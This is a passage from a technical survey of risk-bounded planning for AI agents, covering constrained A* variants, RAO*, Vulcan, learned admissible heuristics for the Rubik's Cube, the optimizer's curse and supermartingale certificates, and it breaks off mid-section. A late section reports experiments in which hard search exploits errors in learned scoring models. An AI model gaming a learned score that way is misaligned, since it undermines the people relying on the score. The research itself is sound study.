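Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A*, and Negative Weights*, present an algorithm called NWRCA*, which handles any number of limits. With risk as the only limited quantity, it works roughly as follows:

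1. Search backwards from the goal, once for cost and once for risk, to find the lowest remaining cost and the lowest remaining risk at every state.
2. Select the open node with the lowest estimated total cost. Stop if this is higher than the cost of a plan already found.
3. Discard the node if an earlier expansion of the same state had the same risk or less.
4. If the node is at the goal, record the plan and go back to step 2.
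5. Otherwise, expand the node. Discard any successor whose risk so far and lowest remaining risk together exceed the limit, put the others on the open list, and go back to step 2.

In the example, when NWRCA* first expands m, it discards the fast route, which would bring the total risk to 12.6%, and puts a goal node of cost 8 on the open list. It next considers the safe arrival at m, which has an estimated total cost of 6. Because this arrival's risk of 1% is lower than the first arrival's 5%, NWRCA* expands m again and reaches the goal at a cost of 6.

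Both estimates at m are exact, but no single route achieves both. Salzman and colleagues explain that the full estimate for a state is a set of (cost, risk) pairs, which at m would be (1, 8%) and (6, 0%). A planner with this set could work out that the lower-cost arrival leads to a total cost of at least 8, and would need to expand m only once, through the safe arrival. But computing and using such sets often takes more time than it saves.

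Ahmadi and colleagues tested NWRCA* on 400 problems from four US road maps, the largest with over a million nodes. The task was to find the shortest route within limits on travel time and on a measure of how many roads meet at the junctions along the way. The harder version also limited the number of road segments. Each algorithm had an hour per problem.

| Algorithm | Solved with two limits | Solved with three limits |
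|---|---|---|
| NWRCA* | 399 | 371 |
| ERCA* (2023) | 331 | 273 |
| RCBDA* (2019) | 296 | 240 |

With several limits, storing one number per state is no longer enough, and the search may have to compare each new path to a state with a list of earlier ones. Adding a third limit raised NWRCA*'s average time on the New York map from 1.35 to 18.95 seconds.

Problems with a single limit have become much easier to solve. Ahmadi, Tack and colleagues (2022) recount in *Enhanced Methods for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* that a well-known earlier method left 28% of one set of large problems unsolved, even with two days for each. A later algorithm based on A* solved every problem in the set within nine minutes.

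These results may not carry over to AI agents. In route-finding, distance and travel time mostly rise together, which limits the number of undominated pairs. An agent's careful options are often slower, so more pairs may remain undominated. The backward searches in step 1 also require a complete map and a known goal.

Planners can save more time by accepting approximate answers. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) builds on A*pex, an algorithm that groups paths to the same place and keeps one to represent each group. The user sets the percentage by which the result may be worse on each objective. If the tolerance for risk is 5%, a plan with a risk of about 10.5% can replace one with a risk of 10%, so the developer would have to set a stricter limit to compensate.

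### Why a fixed price for risk can miss the best plan

A simpler approach is to minimise cost + λ × risk for some fixed weight λ. Each path then has a single number, and ordinary A* works again if it measures risk on the logarithmic scale. But in the example, no value of λ selects the best plan. With risk as a plain probability, the plan of cost 6 beats the plan of cost 3 only if

6 + 0.0892λ < 3 + 0.126λ, so λ > 81.5,

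and it beats the plan of cost 8 only if

6 + 0.0892λ < 8 + 0.05λ, so λ < 51.

On the logarithmic scale, λ would have to be both above 73 and below 47, which is also impossible. A developer who starts with a low weight and raises it until the plan meets the limit will get the plan of cost 8, which ordinary A* also found.

On a chart of cost against risk, the plan of cost 6 lies above the straight line between the plans of cost 3 and cost 8. Hernández and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss undominated solutions in this position, whatever the weights.

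A fixed weight is reasonable if the user can say how much extra cost a given reduction in risk justifies, but it does not enforce a limit on risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) makes the same criticism of planners that assign a large penalty to failure, because the penalty cannot guarantee any bound on the probability of failure.

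### Dividing the limit among the steps

Ono and colleagues' planner for aircraft and spacecraft uses an upper bound on risk that is easy to compute, the sum of the risks of each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step fails is never more than this sum, whether or not the failures are independent. For the best plan in the example, the sum is 9% and the true risk is 8.9%.

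The planner can rely on the sum only if the figures for the individual steps are not too low. The sum is an upper bound, so it can justify approving a plan but not pruning one. For example, the risks of two independent steps at 5.1% each add up to 10.2%, but the true combined risk is 9.9%.

Ono and colleagues turn this bound into a planning method called risk allocation. The planner divides the risk limit among the steps, keeps each step within its share, and chooses the shares that give the lowest-cost plan. They illustrate it with a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. The best plan leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where cutting close shortens the path, and a wide margin elsewhere. In the state-m example, allowing 5% for each half of the journey rules out the fast route and leads to a cost of 8, while a split of 2% and 8% allows the plan of cost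 6.

The sum is close to the true risk when steps fail independently and the limit is small. Ono and colleagues put the true risk at about 0.99% for a limit of 1%. In the worst case, all the steps fail together, and the true risk of a plan with N equally risky steps is 1/N of the sum. For example, if there is a 1% chance that an agent has misread a request, and the misreading would make all 50 steps of its plan harmful, the sum is 50% but the true risk is 1%. A planner that relied on the sum would reject this plan under a limit of 10%.

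## RAO*: pruning branching plans with an estimate that never overstates risk

An agent often learns something while it acts, so a good plan is a tree with a branch for each thing the agent might observe. RAO* searches for such plans under a limit on the probability of failure. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) presented it in *RAO*, along with an "admissible" estimate of risk that the search uses to cut branches early. They demonstrated it on restoring power supply after faults and on planning for autonomous science agents. Santana explains in *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk* that the name is short for "Risk-bounded AO*". AO* is a relative of A* for trees that mix choices with chance.

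### Beliefs in place of states

A* assumes that the planner knows which state the agent is in, but an agent about to delete old files may not know whether the backup is intact. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the state directly but gets an observation after each action. The planner assigns a probability to every possible state, and these probabilities form the belief state, or belief. The planner updates the belief using Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

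Suppose the backup is damaged with probability 10%, and the agent can run a check that detects 80% of damaged backups and never flags an intact one. A clean result lowers the probability of damage to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. An agent that deletes the files at once loses data with probability 10%. If it checks first and deletes only after a clean result, the probability is 2%. A limit of 5% allows the second plan but not the first.

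Comparing beliefs also solves the hidden-fault problem from the first section, where A* kept the safer of two routes to a midpoint and so discarded the only one that could be completed. Surviving route A shows that the fault is in component 1, and surviving route B shows that it is in component 2. The agent's belief at the midpoint therefore depends on its route, so the planner doesn't treat the two arrivals as duplicates.

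The tree has a separate node for every history of actions and observations, which makes the search much larger. If the agent can see the state, histories that lead to the same state at the same time can share a node. Alyassi and Khonji (2021) use this in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* to formulate a planning problem whose size grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

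### Execution risk

RAO* limits a plan's execution risk, which is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at any time from now until the last planned step. There are two ways to fail from a belief b onward. The agent may already be in an unsafe state, or it may be safe now and fail later. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σ P(o) · er(b_o)

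r(b) is the probability that the current state is unsafe. The sum is over the observations o that can follow the policy's next action, P(o) is the probability of o given that the agent is safe now, and b_o is the belief after o. At the last step, er(b) is r(b).

*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives an example of a robot on a grid whose short route has two steps, each with a 10% chance of slipping into a fire. The execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a limit of 20% allows the route and a limit of 10% rules it out.

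The later beliefs must also account for the agent's survival so far. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes each of two steps fail half the time. The first step fails with probability 5%. If it succeeds, the probability of a fault drops to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, so the second step fails with probability 2.6%. The execution risk is 5% + 0.95 × 2.6% = 7.5%. A planner that kept the original 10% for the second step would get 9.75%, which overstates the risk and could lead it to discard an acceptable plan.

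Expected reward doesn't depend on this condition unless failure ends the task, so a planner may need two sets of beliefs. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) call this a drawback of the approach because it complicates the algorithm considerably.

### How the search works

RAO* uses two estimates at beliefs it has not yet expanded. The estimate of remaining reward never understates what the agent could still earn, and the estimate of remaining risk never overstates the lowest remaining risk. Both are optimistic. In outline, the search works as follows:

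1. Start from the initial belief.
2. In the part of the tree explored so far, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated risk is within the limit.
3. Expand an unexplored belief that this policy can reach, adding every action and every observation that could follow.
4. Recompute reward and risk from the new beliefs back to the start, and cut any action whose lowest possible risk exceeds its limit.
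5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen policy reaches no unexplored beliefs.

The stopping rule resembles that of A*. When the search ends, the estimates of reward and risk are exact for the chosen policy but may still be optimistic for the others. If step 2 always finds the best policy in the explored part, no other policy can turn out better.

There are several ways to get an admissible risk estimate. The crudest counts only the probability that the current state is unsafe. Control Engineering's *Planning algorithms for automatic contingency planning* mentions another, which uses knowledge of the application, such as the geometry of possible routes. A third solves an easier version of the problem in which the agent can see the state. Khonji and Khalifa suggest this for reward, and it works for risk too because an agent that sees more can ignore the extra information, so its lowest risk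 is never higher. Value iteration also gives an admissible estimate when it stops early, since it approaches the lowest risk from below.

### How the limit passes to each branch

Suppose the limit at a belief b is Δ. Rearranging the recursion gives the limit for the branch that follows observation i:

Δ_i = [ (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σ P(j) · L(j) ] / P(i)

The sum runs over the other observations j, and L(j) is the lower bound on the risk after j. The risk limit for branch i is what remains after subtracting the risk at the present belief and the least risk that the other branches could add.

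For example, suppose the risk limit is 10%, the agent has a 2% chance of already being in an unsafe state, and an action has two possible observations. The common one has a probability of 70% and a lower bound on risk of 3%, and the rare one has a probability of 30% and a lower bound of 20%. The limits are then 3.1% for the common branch and 20.2% for the rare one. The action passes because both lower bounds are within these limits, even though the rare branch's lower bound is twice the 10% limit for the whole plan.

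If further search raises the lower bound on the rare branch's risk to 21%, the lowest possible total risk becomes 10.2%, and RAO* cuts the action. It has to cut the whole action because the agent cannot prevent the rare observation.

The agent has to keep the plan's limits as it carries out the plan. If it sees the rare observation and then replans with the original limit of 10%, it will find that no acceptable plan exists, even though it has done nothing wrong.

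Zhitnikov and Indelman object to this averaging over observations because it hides how the risk is distributed among them. They acknowledge that RAO* partly addresses this by enforcing a limit at every belief. Their own constraint requires that, with at least a chosen probability, every belief in the sequence gives the safe states enough weight. A user who would not want the agent to continue at a risk of 20%, however rarely that happens, might prefer such a constraint.

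### Why the cut keeps every plan within the limit

For any policy whose execution risk is within the limit, RAO*'s lower bound at each belief the policy reaches is no higher than the policy's own risk from there. For unexplored beliefs, this follows from admissibility, since the estimate never exceeds the lowest remaining risk that any policy can achieve. For explored beliefs, RAO* applies the recursion to estimates of later risk that are never too high, then takes the smallest result among the available actions. Neither step can raise the bound above the policy's risk, as long as RAO* has not cut the policy's own actions.

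RAO* never cuts an action of a policy that meets the risk limit, because it only cuts actions whose lower bound on risk is above the limit. Such a policy's risk is at most the limit at the start. If that is true at one belief, it is also true at each belief that follows, because RAO* sets aside no more risk for the other branches than the policy uses there. The lower bound for each of the policy's actions is therefore at most the policy's risk, which is at most the limit.

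The proof requires the planner to subtract only the lowest possible risk of the other branches. If it subtracts the risk of the actions it currently prefers there, the limit can be too strict, and the planner may prune a good plan.

The proof does not use consistency. If the estimate is inconsistent, the lower bound on risk at a belief can fall when RAO* expands that belief. Both values are valid lower bounds, so the planner can keep the higher one, much as pathmax does. An estimate that overstates risk is worse, because RAO* may prune an action and never expand the beliefs that would have corrected the error.

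### Stopping the search early

While the search is running, RAO* can report a risk far below the true one. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, with a risk limit of 2/3. They suppose RAO* stops after exploring every relevant state except one, u. The crude estimate puts the risk from u at zero, so the best policy so far appears to fail with probability 1/4, which is within the limit. Its true risk is 3/4, because failures beyond u add another 1/2.

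RAO* would have found the error if it had expanded u. But the order of expansion depends on the estimates, so the user cannot count on RAO* reaching u in time. This is a practical problem because an AI agent usually has to act before its planner has explored everything. The estimate in the example is admissible, so admissibility does not prevent this problem.

The only safe assumption about an unexplored branch is that it always fails. If the planner assumes this of u, it calculates a risk of at least 3/4 and does not approve the policy. Chatterjee and colleagues base their algorithm, RAMCP, on this idea. It keeps an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. The bound starts at 1 and falls only as the search finds complete histories that satisfy the constraint.

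RAMCP defines failure as ending with a total reward below some threshold. Before each action, it runs many simulated histories and stores the successful ones in a separate tree. It then uses linear programming to find the best policy within that tree that meets the risk limit, and takes that policy's first action. For RAO* to handle the same problem, each state would have to include the time and the reward so far.

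An upper bound of this kind takes a lot of computation when the risk limit is low. With a limit of 1%, the search must find successful histories that cover at least 99% of the probability. Chatterjee and colleagues' practical version puts a time limit on some of its searches, and it then meets the risk limit only approximately.

Zhitnikov and Indelman make a related criticism of RAO*'s pruning test. Passing it is necessary for an action to be acceptable but not sufficient, so the planner still has to check the actions that remain. They consider this an unnecessary burden. Passing their own test is both necessary and sufficient, but for their constraint on sequences of beliefs rather than for execution risk.

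### Plans that toss a coin

RAO* looks only for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. A randomised policy can earn more reward within the same risk limit. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a risk of 10%, another has no reward and no risk, and the risk limit is 5%. The only acceptable deterministic choice earns nothing. Tossing a fair coin between the two plans gives an expected reward of 5 at a risk of 5%. If the first plan's reward were 1,000, the coin toss would give an expected reward of 500, so the loss from excluding randomised policies has no upper limit. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, Santana and colleagues had already recognised that randomised policies are more powerful.

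Randomised policies are also easier to compute. When the agent can see the state, linear programming finds the best one in time polynomial in the size of the model. Khonji, Jasour and Williams prove in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for plans with two steps. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a situation the agent might face after its first step. Packing the item means taking a risky action there, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the risk.

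The case for deterministic policies is mostly practical. Khonji and colleagues argue that users rarely trust chance in safety-critical decisions. Ayton and Williams (2018) add in *Vulcan* that deterministic plans are easier to interpret and repeat, and that randomised ones are hard to execute reliably across several agents. The coin toss is also an odd safety measure, because if it lands on the risky plan, the agent knowingly follows a plan with twice the permitted risk.

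### Whether RAO* finds the best plan

Santana and colleagues describe RAO*'s policies as optimal among deterministic ones. Chatterjee and colleagues and Ayton and Williams repeat this claim. Three later papers, all with Khonji as first author, contradict it. Khonji and colleagues, including RAO* co-author Williams, write that RAO* can report a problem as infeasible when a complete plan exists. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, state that RAO* does not always return an optimal plan and does not bound how far its plan is from optimal. Khonji and Khalifa write that its policies may be arbitrarily far from optimal.

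Khonji and Khalifa also tested it. Their own algorithm, HILP, uses the same kinds of estimates but chooses the best policy in the explored tree with an exact integer program. On a five-by-five grid with unreliable movement and a risk limit of 10%, they obtained the following averages over 25 trials:

| Steps planned | Nodes in the full tree | Nodes explored by RAO* | Expected cost, RAO* | Expected cost, HILP |
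|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 785 | 337 | 9.75 | 8.93 |
| 4 | 9,425 | 1,309 | 10.78 | 9.68 |
| 5 | 113,105 | 5,170 | 11.20 | 10.36 |
| 6 | 1,357,265 | 25,393 | 11.66 | 10.86 |

RAO* explores only about 2% of the tree at six steps, but its plans have costs 7% to 11% higher than HILP's. For up to five steps, an integer program over the whole tree gave the same costs as HILP, so RAO*'s plans were not optimal.

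HILP's plans had lower costs in all 24 comparisons, which covered three risk limits and two grid sizes. However, these amount to fewer than 24 independent tests. For plans of three and four steps, the costs on the 100-by-100 grid are exactly 190 higher than on the smaller grid, which is the extra distance to the goal, so the robot faced essentially the same local problem on both.

The likely cause is how RAO* chooses a policy in step 2. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne describe it as selecting, at each level, the action with the highest expected reward that meets the constraint. But the branches share one risk limit, so the best action in one branch depends on how much reward the others could get from the same risk. Suppose two situations are equally likely and the overall limit is 5%. Taking a 10% risk gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 10 in the second. Either choice adds 5% to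 the overall risk, so the plan can include only one. A planner that chooses for the first situation without considering the second uses the whole limit there, for an expected reward of 0.5 instead of 5.

This is the same mistake that A* made at state m in the previous section, when it kept only the lowest-cost arrival. It could also explain the false reports of infeasibility. If the first branch uses up the risk allowance and the second can't be completed without some risk, a planner that doesn't revisit its first choice finds no acceptable plan.

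This does not contradict the proof about pruning, because the fault would lie in how the planner divides the risk among the branches it keeps. Khonji and Khalifa also used a public implementation of RAO*, so differences from the original algorithm could explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who needs the best plan should not rely on RAO* to find it.

### Vulcan's local test

Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, avoids the shared limit by testing each history separately. It is for agents that can see the state, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search. When a history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the last action and continues as if that action had never existed. If every safe history of a plan passes, the whole plan is within the limit.

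A simple test of this type, for a limit of 10%, would require the step-by-step survival probabilities along every history to multiply to at least 90%. The plan's overall survival probability is an average of these products, so it is also at least 90%. But the test would also reject some acceptable plans, such as the earlier one with the rare 20% branch. Some histories through that branch have a product of 78% or less, even if the plan's total risk is only 9.9%. Vulcan's errors are therefore the opposite of those made by RAO*'s cut, which keeps every acceptable plan along with some unacceptable ones.

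Vulcan's test is more flexible than this simple one because it lets the user permit more risk when the expected reward is higher. On problems small enough to solve exactly, Vulcan's plans were on average a few percent worse than the best. Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state, and more than ten times faster than heuristic search on large problems. It took three minutes to produce a plan for a problem with about 35 trillion states.

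Vulcan needs no estimate of remaining risk, which helps in unfamiliar environments, where Ayton and Williams note that good estimates are hard to construct. They also note that in the worst case RAO* has to recompute its policy each time it adds new states. But Vulcan searches by sampling, so it does not follow every outcome to the last step. It concentrates on the likely outcomes, and in the unlikely ones its plan may satisfy the risk limit only for the first few steps.

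## Learning an estimate that never overstates: the Rubik's Cube experiments

RAO*'s pruning is safe only if its risk estimate is never too high. A planner with an exact model of the problem can calculate such an estimate. An AI agent's planner would more likely use a trained neural network, and ordinary training produces estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

In 2019, Agostinelli and colleagues published DeepCubeA, whose network learned to estimate how many moves a scrambled Rubik's Cube is from the solved position. A weighted version of A* used the estimate to find solutions. But the estimate is inadmissible, as Sahay points out, so the solutions can be longer than necessary. In _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_, Futuhi and Sturtevant nearly eliminated overestimates on the same puzzle.

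### Pattern databases

The cube has about 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states, far too many to store a distance for each. A pattern database ignores part of the puzzle and stores exact distances for the rest. The 8-corner database, for instance, ignores the edge pieces and stores the fewest moves needed to solve the corners. The corners have 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 arrangements, and a breadth-first search from the solved position finds the distance for each one.

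These distances are admissible because any sequence of moves that solves the whole cube also solves its corners. They are also consistent, since one move changes the distance by at most one.

Databases that cover more pieces give better estimates but need more memory. The one for all twelve edges takes 500 GB, according to Futuhi and Sturtevant's companion paper, *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS* (2025). The classical way to shrink a database is to group its entries and keep only the lowest in each group, which keeps the estimates admissible but makes them less informative. Shrinking the 8-corner database by a factor of 23 lowers its average estimate from 8.76 moves to 6.84.

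Futuhi and Sturtevant instead trained a network of about the same size to reproduce the database. They had the right answer for every state, drew their training samples from the whole database, and could check the finished network on every entry.

### A loss function that penalises overestimates

The network gives a probability to each possible number of moves. Let d be the true distance in the database and p_k the probability that the network gives to k moves. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises −ln p_d, which depends only on the probability of the right answer. Futuhi and Sturtevant's loss, Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA), also gives credit for answers that are too low:

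−ln( Σ (k/d)^β · p_k ) − η · ln p_d, summing over k from 1 to d.

Suppose the true distance is 8 moves and the network gives it a probability of 60%. If the other 40% is on 7 moves, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 7/8 = 0.95 with β = 1. If it is on 9 moves, the sum is only 0.6. With η = 0.01, the loss is 0.06 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, while ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both.

Lowering β reduces the penalty for underestimates, which makes the network less likely to overestimate. The term with η keeps its estimates from falling too far below the correct value. When training stalled, Futuhi and Sturtevant lowered both β and η.

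| Database | States | Overstated, ordinary loss | Overstated, CEA | Average estimate, full database | Average, CEA network | Average, compressed database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-corner | 88 million | 0.2% | 0.00003% | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 7-edge | 511 million | 1.4% | 0.002% | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6-edge | 43 million | 9% | 0.009% | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 |

For a fourth database, which stores the differences between the 6-edge distances and those of a smaller database, CEA cut the share of overstated states from 15% to 0.0003%. The error rates for the four databases range from 0.3 to 90 in a million, though Futuhi and Sturtevant summarise them as around one in a million. The reported rate for the 8-corner database corresponds to about 26 overstated states, although they describe it as learned perfectly and the average estimate does match.

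Each of those 26 entries makes the estimate inadmissible for at least one real cube. Applying the shortest solution for the entry's corners in reverse to a solved cube produces a cube with those corners, and its distance from solved is exactly the length of that solution. The network therefore overstates the distance for that cube.

In the companion paper's tests on 50 cubes, searches with a learned 8-corner estimate generated 13 million nodes on average, compared with 29 million with a compressed database of equal size. But they took 5.1 seconds, compared with 2.7, because evaluating the network is slow. The network could be the better choice in an AI agent's planner, where generating a node may itself require a call to a language model.

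### Removing the last overestimates

In *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues obtained a fully admissible network for other puzzles. They write that "High probability is not good enough for A*". Their method adds up the network's probabilities from the lowest distance upwards and returns the first distance at which the total reaches a threshold. They then lower the threshold until the method doesn't overstate the distance for any state in the database. A low enough threshold always exists, because a threshold of zero gives an estimate of zero everywhere.

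In one of their examples, the correct value is 1, but the network gives 2 a probability of 99% and 1 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Lowering the threshold that far corrects the error but also reduces another state's estimate from 9 to 7. Li and colleagues also describe taking the lowest estimate from several networks, each trained on the states whose values the earlier ones overstated. Two networks were enough for a database of 500 million states. An older method by Samadi and colleagues stores the remaining exceptions in a table, which would be easy for 26 states.

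All three methods need the exact answer for every state in the database.

### What an overestimate costs

Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that a few overestimates need not do much harm. If A* may reopen states, the path it finds costs at most

C + the largest value of h(v) − h*(v) on a cheapest path,

where C is the cost of that path. When A* selects a goal node, some open node v on the cheapest path has the lowest possible g. Its f is g + h(v), which equals C + h(v) − h*(v). A* chose the goal node instead, so the path it found costs no more than this. Valenzano and colleagues' bound for searches without reopening adds up the inconsistencies along the path, whereas here only the largest overestimate counts.

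In the four-state graph, raising h(b) to 8 overstates the remaining cost by 2. By the theorem, A* could then return a path of cost up to 9, and it returns one of cost 8.

For risk, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of survival. Suppose that at the worst overestimate along the safest plan, the estimated remaining risk is 20% and the lowest possible is 5%. The plan found then has at least 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, of the safest plan's probability of survival. If the safest plan survives 90% of the time, the plan found survives at least about 76% of the time.

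But the theorem assumes that the estimate is finite at every state from which the goal can be reached. Pruning at a risk limit has the same effect as an infinite estimate, because the planner never returns to a pruned branch. As with Valenzano and colleagues' bound, the guarantee still holds if the limit leaves room for the error, here the largest overestimate.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also bound how far the average overestimate on new problems can exceed the average on the training problems. These bounds assume a fixed graph and independent training and test problems from the same distribution. Most also assume that every step has the same length, and all but one assume a fixed goal. If the estimate can take any value at each state, the error term shrinks roughly with √(n/N), for n states and N training problems, so the bound is informative only when there are more training problems than states.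 For a neural network, their bounds depend mainly on its size, but the 8-corner network has nearly a million weights. A bound on the average also does not rule out a large error in a particular search.

### Why harm data are harder to learn from

The breadth-first search that fills a pattern database tries every move, so nobody will later find a shorter solution. Records of an AI agent's runs, however, cannot prove a lower bound on risk, because there may be a safer continuation that nobody has tried. They can disprove a bound if they include a continuation with less risk than the bound allows.

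In work on smaller puzzles, Sahay tries to remove overestimates by finding the largest one on a set of scrambled puzzles and subtracting it from every estimate. But Sahay measures overestimates against the number of scrambling moves, which can be higher than the true distance. If the last two of three moves cancel out, the puzzle is one move from solved, yet an estimate of 3 isn't counted as an overestimate, though it is two moves too high. The correction can therefore be too small, although Sahay calls it conservative. The networks showed no overestimates in testing, which Sahay presents as empirical evidence and not a universal guarantee. Calibrating a risk model against an agent's observed failure rate has the same flaw, because that rate can be higher than the lowest remaining risk.

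Noisy labels cause a different problem. Sahay's loss squares each error and multiplies it by 100 if the estimate is too high. With exact labels, this only makes the network cautious where it is unsure. But a run of an agent ends either in harm or without it, so the label is 1 or 0. If the true risk is 30%, the estimate that minimises the expected loss is

0.3 / (0.3 + 100 × 0.7) = 0.4%.

This estimate is admissible but almost useless for pruning. With an ordinary squared loss, the best estimate would be 30%, but the network's outputs would then fall both above and below it.

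Checking a risk model is also much harder than checking a network for the cube. Showing with 95% confidence that the model overstates the risk in fewer than one state in a million takes about three million randomly chosen states with no errors, and testers must know the lowest remaining risk at each. People may disagree about what counts as harm, for example whether an agent that deleted an old draft did any damage. If they disagree about even one case in a thousand, the labels are too inconsistent to confirm an error rate of one in a million.

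### A low error rate during a search

If one estimate in a million is too high and the errors are randomly distributed, a search over ten million states will include about ten overestimates. By the theorem above, these affect the result only if they lie on the shortest path. A 13-move solution has only about a 13 in a million chance of containing one, so random overestimates rarely affect a search for a single good plan.

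Approving plans is different, because an error on any unsafe plan can let it through. Suppose a check wrongly passes 2% of unsafe plans, independently of each other. If a planner proposes 100 unsafe plans, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

- With 10 unsafe plans instead of 100, it is 18%.
- If the 100 plans are minor variations on one idea and the check is right or wrong about all of them together, it is 2%.
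- If every plan must also pass a second, independent check with the same error rate, it is about 4%. But if the second check passes half of the unsafe plans that the first one missed, it is still 63%.

The agent follows an unsafe plan that passes only if the planner also ranks it above the safe ones. That is likely if the planner picks the fastest plan that passes and the unsafe plans save time by skipping precautions.

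Choosing the plan with the best score adds its own bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an error that raises an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be chosen. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 options, the average is about 2.

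Suppose 30 plans all have a risk of 5%, and the estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the plan that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 0.9%. This underestimate is smaller when the options really differ, and that finding still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their figures.

A* on the cube avoids this problem. It may explore a branch because the estimate there is too low, but by the time it reaches the goal, it has replaced every estimate with a count of actual moves. A risk planner can't correct its estimates this way if the risk of each step is itself an estimate.

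Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options. If true risks average 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the estimates have a standard error of 2 points, an estimate of 0.9% should become about 4.2%. Another remedy is to choose a plan with one set of data and estimate its risk with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, finds that cross-fitting, a method of this type, works best when the options are similar.

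### Planners that exploit learned scores

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how much search exploits errors in a learned score. They used simulated robots that start from a policy trained to copy demonstrations. At every step, the planner generates 256 variations of the policy's plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that a learned model scores highly. A harder search puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring plans.

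In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, and the model had learned from 300 comparisons by a person. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a gentle search, but never with a hard search. The hard search succeeded every time when it used a perfect score, so the search itself did not cause the failures.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, because the model matched 97% of the human comparisons held back for testing. Another model, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, reached 88%, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Accuracy on typical examples is a poor guide to accuracy on the plans that a search will favour. The same concern applies to pruning thresholds that developers calibrate on past searches.

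The experiments also suggest that a second check should not depend on the same comparisons, or even the same person, as the model it checks. Bakshi and Bose trained five models on the same comparisons and found that the disagreement among them understated their true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because the models shared mistakes. They also used a person's ranking of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals to set the strength of the search. When that person had also provided the model's training comparisons, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. When a different person ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and the robot succeeded in all 10.

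Devoting half of the 500 synthetic comparisons to the planner's own behaviour also raised the robot's success rate at opening the drawer under hard search, from 55% (11 of 20 runs) to 80% (8 of 10).

An error can also come from the predicted outcome rather than the score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied planners that predict what a robot's camera will see and compare it with a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, this comparison distinguished success from failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Averaging similar demonstrations without the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among them solved at most 87.

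More search can also help, however. On PushT, where the robot pushes a block into position, Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures. In 17 of them, a known solution scored better on the planner's own measure than every recorded candidate, so the planner had failed because it never tried a good plan. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, searching harder improved the result on a window-opening task, regardless of how many comparisons the model had learned from.

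A stronger optimiser does not necessarily exploit a model more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners overestimated their future reward by nearly the same amount, and there was no evidence that the gradient-based planner exploited the model more than the planners that sample plans at random.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) offers a reason why planners can differ. Its models lacked a rule of the environment but passed a test on sampled data. A planner that tried random action sequences found a reward that existed only in the models, in the region where they were wrong, and lost heavily by pursuing it. Another planner, which repeatedly refines its best samples, reached that region less often and lost almost nothing with the same models.

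## Learned upper bounds on failure probability that are checked step by step

Futuhi and Sturtevant could check their Rubik's Cube network because a database held the right answer for every state. No such database exists for an AI agent's risk, but a developer can test a risk estimate without one by comparing its value before each step with its expected value afterwards. An estimate that passes this test in every state is an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it can justify approving a plan.

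### The condition and the proof

A supermartingale certificate for a policy is a function V that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every failure state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average, such as a gambler's money in a casino.

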